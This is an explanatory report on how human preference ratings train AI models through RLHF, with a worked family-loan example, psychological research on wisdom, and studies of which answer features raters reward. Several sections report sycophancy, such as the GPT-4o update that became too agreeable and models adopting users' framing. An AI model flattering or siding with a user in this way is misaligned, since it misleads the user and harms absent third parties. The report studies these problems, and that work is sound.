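# Human preference ratings and what raters reward in AI-generated advice

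## How does a person's rating of advice become a reward for an AI model?

Human preference ratings are people's judgements of how good an AI model's answers are. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect them in large numbers to compare versions of a model and to train the next one. Some of the rated answers give facts or fix code, while others give advice, such as whether to leave a job, how to drink less or what to say to a sister after a quarrel. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. People may rate such an answer highly because the advice is wise, or because the answer is long, warm or agrees with the user, and training uses the rating whatever the reason for it.

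Suppose a user tells an assistant that their brother never repaid a loan, and that they want to expose the debt at a family dinner. Answer A agrees and drafts the speech. Answer B comforts the user, asks about the brother's side and suggests a private talk first. A person then has to judge which answer is better, and that judgment has to be turned into a number before a model can be trained on it.

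Developers usually turn people's ratings into a reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, revised September 2026), divides the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models, since superseded, that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published some months before ChatGPT came out, describes the whole process, from collecting ratings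 to training with the reward.

### What a rater is asked to give

A rater, meaning anyone who scores or compares AI answers, can give a single answer a score. Lambert describes a typical five-point scale, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. These scores are easy to collect but hard to compare across raters, because one person's 4 may be another's 3.

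Developers more often ask for a preference comparison, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers to the same question. They do this partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers may also ask how much better the winner is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow a tie. Anthropic reduced the eight points to a win or loss before it trained its reward model, so a rater who found answer A slightly more useful counted the same as one who found answer B appalling.

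Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking raters to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The raters also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether it gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgement, but the researchers used the rankings to train the reward model.

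Ratings collected in everyday use are even simpler. An assistant may show two answers side by side and ask the user to pick one, but most often it puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. A click records approval or disapproval of that answer without comparing it to another, and only from users who choose to click.

Lambert points out that the winning answer in a preference comparison need not be correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the other answer. If answers A and B were both poor advice, the comparison would still produce a winner.

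### Who does the rating

Most published accounts concern paid workers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They chose people who did well on a test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful answers, then gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The workers judged answers to other people's questions, so they had to guess from the text what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

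Experts have knowledge that a general workforce lacks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer on eight factors using a rubric, a written list of criteria. They were far better equipped than most people to see how a reply to a suicidal person might go wrong, but they had only the text, without the patient's history, posture or tone of voice that a clinician would normally use.

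The user who asked the question knows the situation best and will live with the result, but also has a stake in the answer. In the family-dinner case, the person rating the advice is the one who wants to give the speech. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, about whether the person who asks should also rate the answers. Using different people might help against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. But this is harder in a long conversation, because the rater's choice decides how the exchange continues, and someone who only compares finished answers cannot easily carry it on.

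### From comparisons to a reward model

Training an assistant involves far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them in place of the raters. It takes in a question and an answer and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model they had already trained to follow instructions. They removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into words, and trained the rest to produce a score, using rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts (the text that users send to the model).

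No rater ever supplied such a score. The link between choices and scores is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write rA for the reward model's score for answer A and rB for its score for answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp is the exponential function and P is the probability that a rater picks A. With equal scores the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. As A's score pulls ahead the probability climbs towards 1, and as it falls behind the probability sinks towards 0.

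Developers use the formula in reverse, from choices to scores. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A, with its speech, and 30% prefer answer B. Solving for the gap gives

rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50–50 split would give a gap of 0, and a 90–10 split a gap of 2.20.

In practice, the computer reaches that gap by trial and correction. For each comparison, it calculates a penalty, −ln(P), where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the answer the rater chose. With a gap of 0.85, the penalty is 0.36 for each of the 70 raters in a hundred who chose A and 1.20 for each of the 30 who chose B, an average of 0.61. With a gap of zero, the average would be 0.69. With a gap of 2, which implies an 88% chance that a rater prefers A, it would be 0.73, because the penalty for each of the 30 who chose B would be much larger. The average penalty is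 lowest at a gap of 0.85, so training nudges the scores towards it.

Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 0.85 and 0 describe the raters' preferences as well as scores of 100.85 and 100, so a high score means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose the zero point themselves, and they set it so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy that developers train from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

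The gap of 0.85 also combines the raters' different reasons into one number without recording them. Some may have chosen answer A because it took the user's side, others because a finished speech is more useful than a question, and a few because they would have done the same to their own brother. When the reward model later scores advice to someone who wants to shame a colleague at a staff meeting, it relies on whatever features distinguished winning answers from losing ones in its data, and taking the user's side may be one of them.

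To test how well reward models predict the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by raters outside the training groups and 72.4% of choices by raters in them. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which suggests that a reward model predicts a person's choice about as well as another person's choice would.

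### From the reward model to the assistant

In the last step, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model gives the answer a score, which is the reward signal. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with other prompts.

Pushed without restraint, a language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given answer the quantity to increase was, in simplified form,

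reward − β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

where the two probabilities are those of the new and the starting model writing that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled the chance of answer A, the logarithm is 0.69, and with an illustrative β of 0.2 the penalty comes to 0.14. That is small beside a reward gap of 0.85. The penalty limits how far the model moves, and the raters' choices still set the direction, which is how even a slight lean in the ratings can grow in training.

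The method worked as intended. Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

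More recent training combines several reward signals. In a 2025 account, OpenAI said its signals consider whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they match the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a signal for user approval favours the speech at dinner by 0.85, while a signal for good judgement favours the private talk by 0.60. With equal weights, training pushes the model towards the speech. If the weight of the second signal is doubled, training pushes it towards the private talk. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal for its GPT-4o model, and it withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

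### Why advice is harder to rate than arithmetic or code

Developers hardly need raters for arithmetic or code, because they can check a sum against an answer key and run code against tests. Lambert explains that they can automatically label a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. Advice has no answer key, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters' judgements are shaped by their instructions, time pressure and culture. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

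The results of advice also come late. A rater scores answers A and B in a minute or two, while the dinner is days away and the effect on the two brothers' relationship may take a year to show. The rater therefore records perceived quality, or how good the advice seems before anyone knows the result. Jafari and colleagues make the same point about mental health, where consequences unfold over months and years and the rater doesn't see them. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem early on, when they asked raters to mark answers as potentially harmful. They stopped because the question required too much speculation about what people would do with the answers.

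The brother has no part in the conversation. He may owe the money and feel no shame about it, or he may have lost his job, repaid the money to their mother, or understood it as a gift. A paid rater sees only the user's message and can't tell which is true. Jafari and colleagues observe that the same response may help one user and harm another, depending on facts that the rater cannot see. The assistant hardly knows more than the rater. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation".

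Raters can still judge a lot from the text. They can see that answer B allows for a second side to the story and that answer A does not, but they may or may not rate B higher for it.

### Ratings, written principles and model judges in 2026

Developers now combine people's ratings with written statements of how a model should behave and with model judges, which are AI models that score or classify other models' answers. This change was already under way when Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) described the standard path from crowd workers' choices to a trained assistant in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They noted that newer approaches also used preference judgements generated by AI.

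Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) confirms that paid workers still help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in a written constitution, but does not disclose how much weight the workers' preferences and the constitution each have. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, though the leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

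OpenAI trains its models to follow a set of written principles, the Model Spec, and tests them against it. The company argues that a capable model can often do without detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where success is objective, but that being "helpful and safe" involves value judgements that intelligence alone does not settle. In 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users to teach its models how to apply the Spec.

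OpenAI uses a model judge to test whether answers comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts, each with a short rubric. The judge, a version of GPT-5, reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. At an earlier stage, people labelled sample answers as compliant or not, and the researchers checked the rubrics by comparing those labels with the verdicts the rubrics produced. Where the two disagreed, the researchers looked for mistakes in the rubric, the judge's reading of it and the human label.

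## What would make advice wise, and how could that be measured?

To test whether wiser advice gets higher ratings, researchers need a definition of wisdom that does not come from the ratings. Psychologists have worked on a definition for decades, nearly always for people rather than machines, and they now agree on much of it.

### What psychologists mean by wisdom

In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to clarify what they meant by "wisdom". Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, report that the field's approaches converge on metacognition with a moral grounding. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when someone notices that they have heard only one side of a quarrel. The moral grounding is a concern for other people and the common good, without which a manipulator who understood people perfectly would count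 as wise.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, start from a similar definition and ask what a wise AI would be like. In their account, people need wisdom for problems that calculation cannot solve, for example because the values at stake have no common scale. The unpaid loan is such a problem, since the money and the brothers' relationship cannot be measured in the same units. People often handle these problems with rules of thumb, but the rules conflict, as "keep the peace" and "stand up for yourself" do at the family dinner. Much of wisdom is choosing between such rules, and Johnson and colleagues name several strategies for doing so.

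One is intellectual humility, or awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. The assistant has heard only one person's account of the loan. In answer A, it turns that account into a speech without mentioning that anything might be missing. In answer B, it asks about the brother's side, which amounts to admitting that it may not have the full story.

Perspective seeking means drawing on several people's views before deciding. Answer B does better here too, though it includes a question only about the brother, not about the parents or anyone else who would witness the scene.

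Viewpoint balancing means recognising conflicting interests and taking all of them into account. The user wants the money back, or at least an admission. The brother would rather not be shamed, and the rest of the family presumably want a peaceful dinner. Johnson and colleagues also mention an older theory in which wise people balance the short term against the long term. A private talk has an advantage by that standard because a speech can't be taken back, and the user could still give it at a later dinner if the talk came first.

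Context adaptability means recognizing how a situation is like or unlike others. Neither answer shows much of it. A private talk is sensible advice for most families, but this user may have already tried one.

Answer B also comforts the user, and psychologists disagree about whether comfort belongs to wisdom. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, objects that the model agreed in Toronto describes wise reasoning but leaves out the emotional skill that people need in real trouble. She argues that a good adviser has to empathise, but not so much that they lose sight of the larger picture. She cites an earlier survey in which 30 experts rated the importance of various traits to wisdom from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge scored highest, at 8.8, and empathy scored 8.3, slightly above the ability to give good advice. So a rater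 who rewards a warm answer may be rewarding part of what makes it wise.

### When the agreeing answer is the wiser one

Giving wise advice doesn't always require pushing back, as an example from Johnson and colleagues shows. Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money, and she persuades them to compromise for the sake of their relationship. But she would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

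The family dinner example can change in the same way. Suppose the user adds that they have raised the loan with their brother twice in private, that he laughed both times, that he also owes money to two cousins, and that he plans to ask their mother for her savings at the dinner. Answer B now recommends a step that has already failed and asks a question about the brother's side that the user has largely answered. Answer A is wiser because it agrees with the user and helps them warn their mother in time, though it would be better if the speech were short and kept to the facts.

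Real models make this mistake. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of how far AI models flatter and accommodate users, describes attempts to make models less willing to accept users' framing of their problems. Some of the resulting answers were worse. In two cases, people had pointed out that the relationship was toxic, while the model encouraged the user to be more accepting of a boyfriend's behaviour. Another user, whose parents were preventing them from showering, received general hygiene tips.

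Even-handedness carries a similar risk. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of AI and online advice, argues that whether advice balances perspectives or assigns responsibility affects which actions a person can imagine taking. Someone being exploited may need to hear plainly that the other person is at fault. Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) notes that researchers have begun to look for conditions in which the features of wisdom do harm.

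### Four yardsticks for advice

Researchers can judge advice by how the asker rates it, what an expert or a disinterested person thinks of it, whether the asker follows it, and what happens afterwards. These measures can give different results for the same advice.

The asker knows the situation best, and only they can say whether the answer made them feel understood. But people tend to reason less wisely about their own troubles than about other people's. Glück describes an experiment in which people reasoned significantly less wisely about a partner's infidelity when they imagined it happening to themselves than to someone else. Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020), in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, call this a paradox because people know more about their own affairs. An asker who feels hurt can therefore overlook things when rating the answer, such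 as the brother's reasons.

A disinterested judge has no position of their own to defend, and an expert may have seen many similar quarrels. But both know less about this quarrel than the asker does. They may also share the asker's taste for fluent or confident writing, and experts can disagree with one another. Their ratings, like the asker's, may measure only how good the advice seems. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) found no established, validated framework for judging everyday advice on self-discipline. In *When AI Gives Advice*, they asked experienced advice-givers whether a response was "likely to be effective", which is still a measure of perceived quality.

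Researchers can measure whether the asker follows the advice, which is harder to inflate with charm than a rating. But this is a weak measure of quality, because people follow bad advice when it is easy or suits them and ignore good advice when it is hard. The user may also have planned to give the speech whatever the assistant wrote, so researchers need to know what similar people do without advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that this preference did not carry over into behaviour, since donations did not differ between people who received advice and people who received none.

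Outcomes are closest to what people care about, but they are the hardest measure to interpret. Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck; the user might choose the private talk and find the brother drunk that evening. Nobody can observe how the dinner would have gone if the user had chosen differently, so researchers have to compare groups of people who received different advice. They also have to decide whose outcomes count and when to measure them. The speech might recover the money within a week but estrange the user from the brother for ten years. Johnson and colleagues argue that evaluations of wisdom should consider reasoning as well as results, which is a reason to keep a disinterested verdict even when outcomes are available.

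### How researchers score wisdom in people

The best-known performance test is the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm. A participant hears a difficult life problem and talks through what a person could consider and do. Trained raters score the transcript on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with problems, attention to a person's stage of life and circumstances, recognition that people hold different values, and handling of uncertainty.

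Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, used the Berlin test in Austria alongside three self-report questionnaires. They recruited 47 people whom acquaintances had nominated as wise, and 123 others for comparison. They transcribed the Berlin test answers of the nominees and 47 of the others. Ten trained students, two for each criterion, scored from 1 to 7 how closely each answer matched an ideal response.

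The two raters' scores correlated at 0.72 for knowledge of how to deal with problems, 0.53 for uncertainty, and 0.47 for attention to life stage and circumstances, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The last two criteria come closest to intellectual humility and to fitting advice to its context, so the ratings were least reliable on some of the qualities that matter most for advice.

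Validity is a bigger problem. Glück and colleagues describe the correlations between different wisdom measures as surprisingly low, so a person can score high on one and average on another. They found no measure better than the rest by absolute standards. The questionnaires are also weak because someone who agrees with "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" may be wise or may just have a high opinion of themselves.

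Anyone who uses a single total score also assumes that the parts of wisdom belong together. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues point out in *Wisdom Reconsidered* that much of the field assumes, largely without testing it, that humility, perspective-taking and the rest are signs of one underlying trait that is consistent across situations.

Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that someone acts wisely in daily life. Glück admits that she could probably produce an answer that raters would score as wise, and that she still sometimes yells and slams doors. Similarly, an assistant may write a thoughtful essay about a fictional stranger's quarrel and still draft the speech an angry user asks for.

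### How researchers score wisdom in AI models

Some recent tests give models a questionnaire. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) tested nine families of models this way, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and scored them from 0 to 100 on five virtues. Practical wisdom had the highest average, 90.4, compared with 76.9 for temperance, and the models' answers were 90.3% consistent. That consistency shows reliability, but not that the questionnaire measures wisdom or that a model with a high score would ask about the brother. The models also differed less on wisdom than on courage, temperance or justice, so the wisdom score is a poor guide to which model gives wiser advice.

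Tests designed for people can also be hard to interpret when a language model takes them. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a 20-item scale on which people rate how well they understand their own thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and it is unclear what a model's answers to those items describe. Tests with correct answers avoid this problem. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies. Emotional intelligence helps an adviser, but an adviser could also read the brother's feelings correctly and use that knowledge to write a crueller speech.

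Other researchers look at the wording of answers. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) describes a program that searches transcripts of people's answers to dilemmas for verbal markers of wisdom and combines them into a score using 21 rules. With AI models, markers like these may reflect style more than judgement. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) counted statements about beliefs or feelings in models' replies to everyday moral questions. More than five appeared in 68% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies and 18% of GPT 4.1 Mini's. These counts don't measure whether the models understood anyone's feelings correctly.

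Humility is especially easy to imitate. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models' answers included reminders that reasonable people can disagree, apologies for the models' limitations and questions about what the user thought. According to the study, such language can blur the line between moral analysis and "a trained service persona". *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) links intellectual humility in people to more accurate judgement and forecasting. That evidence does not establish the same link in a model that has learned to add phrases such as "but you know your brother best" to its answers.

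Johnson and colleagues propose a more demanding test. Researchers would write new, detailed versions of the dilemmas psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people, since the originals may be in models' training data. Human raters would score the answers on criteria fixed in advance, and model judges could take over if their scores matched the humans'. Even with this test, they write, an answer "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons", and they don't think any test can replace experience in the real world.

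Studies that scored the same AI advice for both wisdom and raters' preferences would provide the most useful comparison for the question of ratings, but a search found none. Such a study would need pairs of answers to the same questions, raters who choose between them as they do for training, and a separate panel that scores each answer for wisdom without seeing the raters' choices.

### Does wisdom depend on values?

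A sceptic could reply that the panel would only be recording its own values. Someone who values honesty most may think a debt between brothers should be out in the open, while someone who values family harmony most may find even the private talk too much. Scoring criteria can also favour particular values. One of the Berlin criteria rewards people for recognising that others hold different values, and Glück and colleagues illustrate it with an idealised answer about couples who differ over work and family, which includes the line "There is never one person who is 'right' in such conflicts." That would be poor advice if applied to a brother who is after his mother's savings.

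Culture also matters. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* scored the same answers on the Berlin criteria and on a set of Chinese ones. Student raters could not reliably score one Chinese criterion, "spirituality of disengagement", so the researchers had to bring in two older raters.

Some evidence suggests that wisdom is more than a projection of the judge's own beliefs. Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019), in *Wisdom and value orientations*, asked people to describe their own values and those of a very wise person. Participants consistently thought that wise people care most about independent thought and the welfare of others, both those close to them and people in general. They also thought wise people respected tradition more than they themselves did. Scores on several of the study's wisdom tests were unrelated to the test takers' own values. These results suggest a widely shared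 picture of wisdom, at least among these participants, though that picture could still reflect a bias they had in common.

A better reply is that judges can identify some failures without first agreeing on values. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, suggests asking whether the request affects anyone besides the person making it, and whether anyone can undo the action. Answer A fails on both counts in the original case. Someone who puts honesty first and someone who puts harmony first can agree that it doesn't address whether the brother has already repaid the money to their mother, even if they would disagree about what to do once that was known. Johnson and colleagues make a related argument for aligning AI with good reasoning strategies rather than with the "right" values.

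The reply can rule out an answer that ignores the brother, but it cannot rank two answers that both consider him but weigh honesty and harmony differently. It also assumes that the brother's interests matter. A user who believes that a man who doesn't pay his debts has forfeited any consideration would reject that assumption, but would still need to find out whether the debt is real.

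## Which features of an answer raise its rating?

A rater can judge an answer only by its text, whatever wisdom requires. To find out which qualities of the text raters reward, researchers first compared AI advice with advice from people, without telling the raters who wrote which.

### Blind comparisons with human advisers

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns, including Dear Abby and The Ethicist, with the columnists' own. GPT-4 has long since been superseded. The researchers removed any phrase that gave away the author, then had 404 online workers each read one question with both answers and choose which was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall. Most preferred GPT-4's answer on all five. Only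 54% correctly identified the computer's answer, about what they would achieve by guessing.

However, ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long as the columnists', averaging 280.9 words to their 142.2. Howe and colleagues therefore ran a second survey, with 401 participants, after telling ChatGPT to use fewer words than the columnist had used for the same question. Its answers now averaged 143.2 words, and participants still preferred them on all five counts. So length doesn't explain the whole preference. It may still have contributed in the first survey, but nobody compared ChatGPT's long answers directly with its short ones.

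Clinicians might be harder to impress. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) showed 43 Swedish-speaking psychologists and psychotherapists pairs of answers to readers' letters in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. One answer in each pair came from the newspaper's experts and the other from a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers gave the chatbot 20 earlier columns, told it to imitate a psychologist writing for the paper, and removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, from its answers.

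The clinicians gave the chatbot higher scores for emotional empathy. The odds of a chatbot answer scoring above any given point on the five-point scale were 1.79 times the odds for an expert's answer. For scientific quality, the chatbot averaged 3.46 and the experts 3.21, but the difference was not statistically significant. Franke Föyen and colleagues had planned to recruit at least 64 clinicians but stopped early for lack of time and money, so they could have missed a modest difference in either direction. They also used only six letters, and one columnist had written most of the expert replies.

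Both studies compare whole answers. A chatbot's reply differs from a columnist's in length, tone, structure and content, and a columnist may be writing as much for the paper's other readers as for the person who sent the letter. People liked the AI answers, but the results don't show which features were responsible.

### Does it matter who people think wrote the advice?

The clinicians also guessed who had written each answer and were right 45% of the time. Answers they attributed to an expert averaged 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for those they attributed to AI. They preferred the advice they believed an expert had written 93.55% of the time, regardless of who had written it.

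Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts. But the clinicians guessed who wrote each answer on the same form they used to score it. Someone who found a reply cold may have concluded that a machine wrote it, in which case their low opinion of the reply caused the guess. To measure the label's effect, researchers have to assign it at random.

Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, first confirmed that people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's dating advice as more effective, better and more authentic than advice from online workers. They then showed the same ChatGPT text to a new group, telling some that ChatGPT wrote it and others that an online worker did. People who believed ChatGPT wrote the advice rated it 0.30 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.59 lower for authenticity. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically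 vary.) These differences are much smaller than the gap of nearly two standard deviations between the clinicians' two groups of answers, so much of that gap probably came from clinicians attributing the answers they liked to experts.

Medical advice shows a similar effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read identical answers to patients' questions on subjects such as giving up smoking and agoraphobia. Each answer was labelled as coming from a physician, an AI or a physician working with an AI. In the first of two experiments, mentioning AI lowered ratings of reliability and empathy by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not the label also named a physician. The labels did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. In the second experiment, people were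 also less willing to follow advice that carried an AI label, although they were about as likely to save a link to the AI service as to the physician's.

AI answers can still be rated above human ones when they are labelled as AI. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people across four studies to compare replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. Raters found GPT-4's replies more compassionate than those of crisis line volunteers, even when they knew which replies were GPT-4's. However, the volunteers normally help people by telephone, and the task was to respond with compassion, not to give advice.

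These effects matter much less for training than when people choose between an AI's advice and a person's, because both answers in a preference comparison usually come from AI models. A rater who distrusts AI will distrust both, and so has to choose between them based on the text.

### What raters rewarded in PRISM

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM, a public dataset that allows a closer look at the text of answers. Participants from many countries held several conversations with AI models, some about their values, some about controversial topics and some on any subject they liked. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) reanalysed these first answers, a total of 29,347 written by 21 models and rated by 1,396 people.

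Chen and colleagues used a program to measure twelve features of each answer, then estimated how ratings varied with each feature among answers to the same message. Their regression equation, with the subscripts left out, is

s = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ + π + ε

Here, s is one person's rating of one answer. The baseline α is the same for all answers in a conversation but can differ between conversations. Each x measures one feature of an answer relative to the other answers in the conversation, in standard deviations. Each β is the number of rating points associated with a difference of one standard deviation in that feature when the other features stay the same. The term μ accounts for some models being better liked than others, π accounts for the answer's position on the screen, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

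The baseline, α, is the main reason the comparison is fair. Suppose a generous participant gives four answers 95, 85, 80 and 60, and a strict one gives the same four 65, 55, 50 and 30. The strict participant's baseline is 30 points lower, and once α accounts for that difference, the two sets of ratings are identical. The baseline also removes the effect of a question that every model answered badly.

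| Feature | What the program measured | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | similarity in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | list items, headings and lines in bold | +1.93 |
| Coherence | absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Viewpoint phrases | "on the other hand", "some people think" | +0.65 |
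| Validation phrases | "great question", "I totally understand" | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | "be careful", "seek professional help" | +0.05 |
| Refusal language | "as an AI", "I am unable to answer" | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings. It was measured on a logarithmic scale, so going from 50 words to 100 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. Relevance had the next strongest association, so raters were responding to more than length. Phrases that acknowledge other viewpoints, which answer B in the family-dinner case might well contain, had little association with ratings, and stock cautions had almost none. Stock phrases of praise and understanding also had very little, but the program only counted phrases and could not detect whether an answer took the user's side.

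None of these effects is large compared with the spread of the ratings. In a typical conversation, the best-liked answer scored 52 points more than the least-liked. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised that to 25.6%. Nearly three quarters of the variation was therefore unexplained, and good judgement could account for part of it.

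Models differ in many ways besides length, so Chen and colleagues also examined later turns of the conversations, in which participants rated two answers from the same model. Longer answers still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. Relevance, coherence and refusal language were related to ratings in the same direction as before, but the small advantage of viewpoint phrases disappeared. Using the weights from the opening answers, Chen and colleagues correctly predicted which answer a participant preferred 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

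Length was also more valuable when the user had written a longer message, and more valuable for controversial topics than for unguided conversations. Someone who writes several paragraphs about a personal problem may reasonably expect more than a brief reply.

PRISM is an imperfect guide to advice today. Its models all date from 2023, its conversations covered general subjects, and its raters were paid workers in short sessions. Kirk and colleagues also capped the length of answers, so the median was 57 words, and 12.9% of the answers that Chen and colleagues analysed stopped mid-sentence. A columnist in Howe's surveys wrote more than twice the median. The preference for length in PRISM is therefore mostly a preference for a full paragraph over a few lines, and it doesn't show whether raters would prefer 800 words of advice to 400. The figures are also associations, since nobody varied the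 length of an answer to see how its rating would change.

### Do people know what they reward?

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important several qualities were in an AI's answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. The survey didn't mention length or formatting.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they said they wanted. They first used text measures designed to match the survey's wording, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative" and counts of caution phrases for safety. On average, people who put more weight on a quality gave no more credit than others did to answers that scored higher on its text measure.

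The result changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other people's impressions. After each conversation, participants had rated the answer they liked best for factuality, helpfulness and other qualities. Chen and colleagues averaged one half of the participants' ratings for each model. In the other half, people who cared more about factuality gave higher ratings to models that the first half had found factual, and the same held on average across the seven qualities tested. For each standard deviation of extra importance that someone placed on a quality, the reward for it rose by 0.85 rating points, compared with 0.00 for the text measures.

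A general liking for good models doesn't explain this. When Chen and colleagues mismatched the pairs, for instance by testing whether people who cared about one quality favoured models known for another, the average effect was −0.06. The averaged impressions may still have an unfair advantage, because an average over many people is steadier than a count from one short answer.

A simple explanation is that the text measures were poor. Counts of numbers and capital letters were almost unrelated to whether participants found an answer factual. Length was a better predictor, as participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. They also perceived answers with lists and headings as more helpful. A person can sincerely want informative advice and still judge how informative it is partly by its length.

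If so, asking raters for their reasons would not reveal the effect of length. Participants' stated reasons for choosing an answer were associated with their impressions of it (standardised association 0.55) but barely with measured differences in length (0.03). Spontaneous complaints were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones.

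### Does a confident tone hide mistakes?

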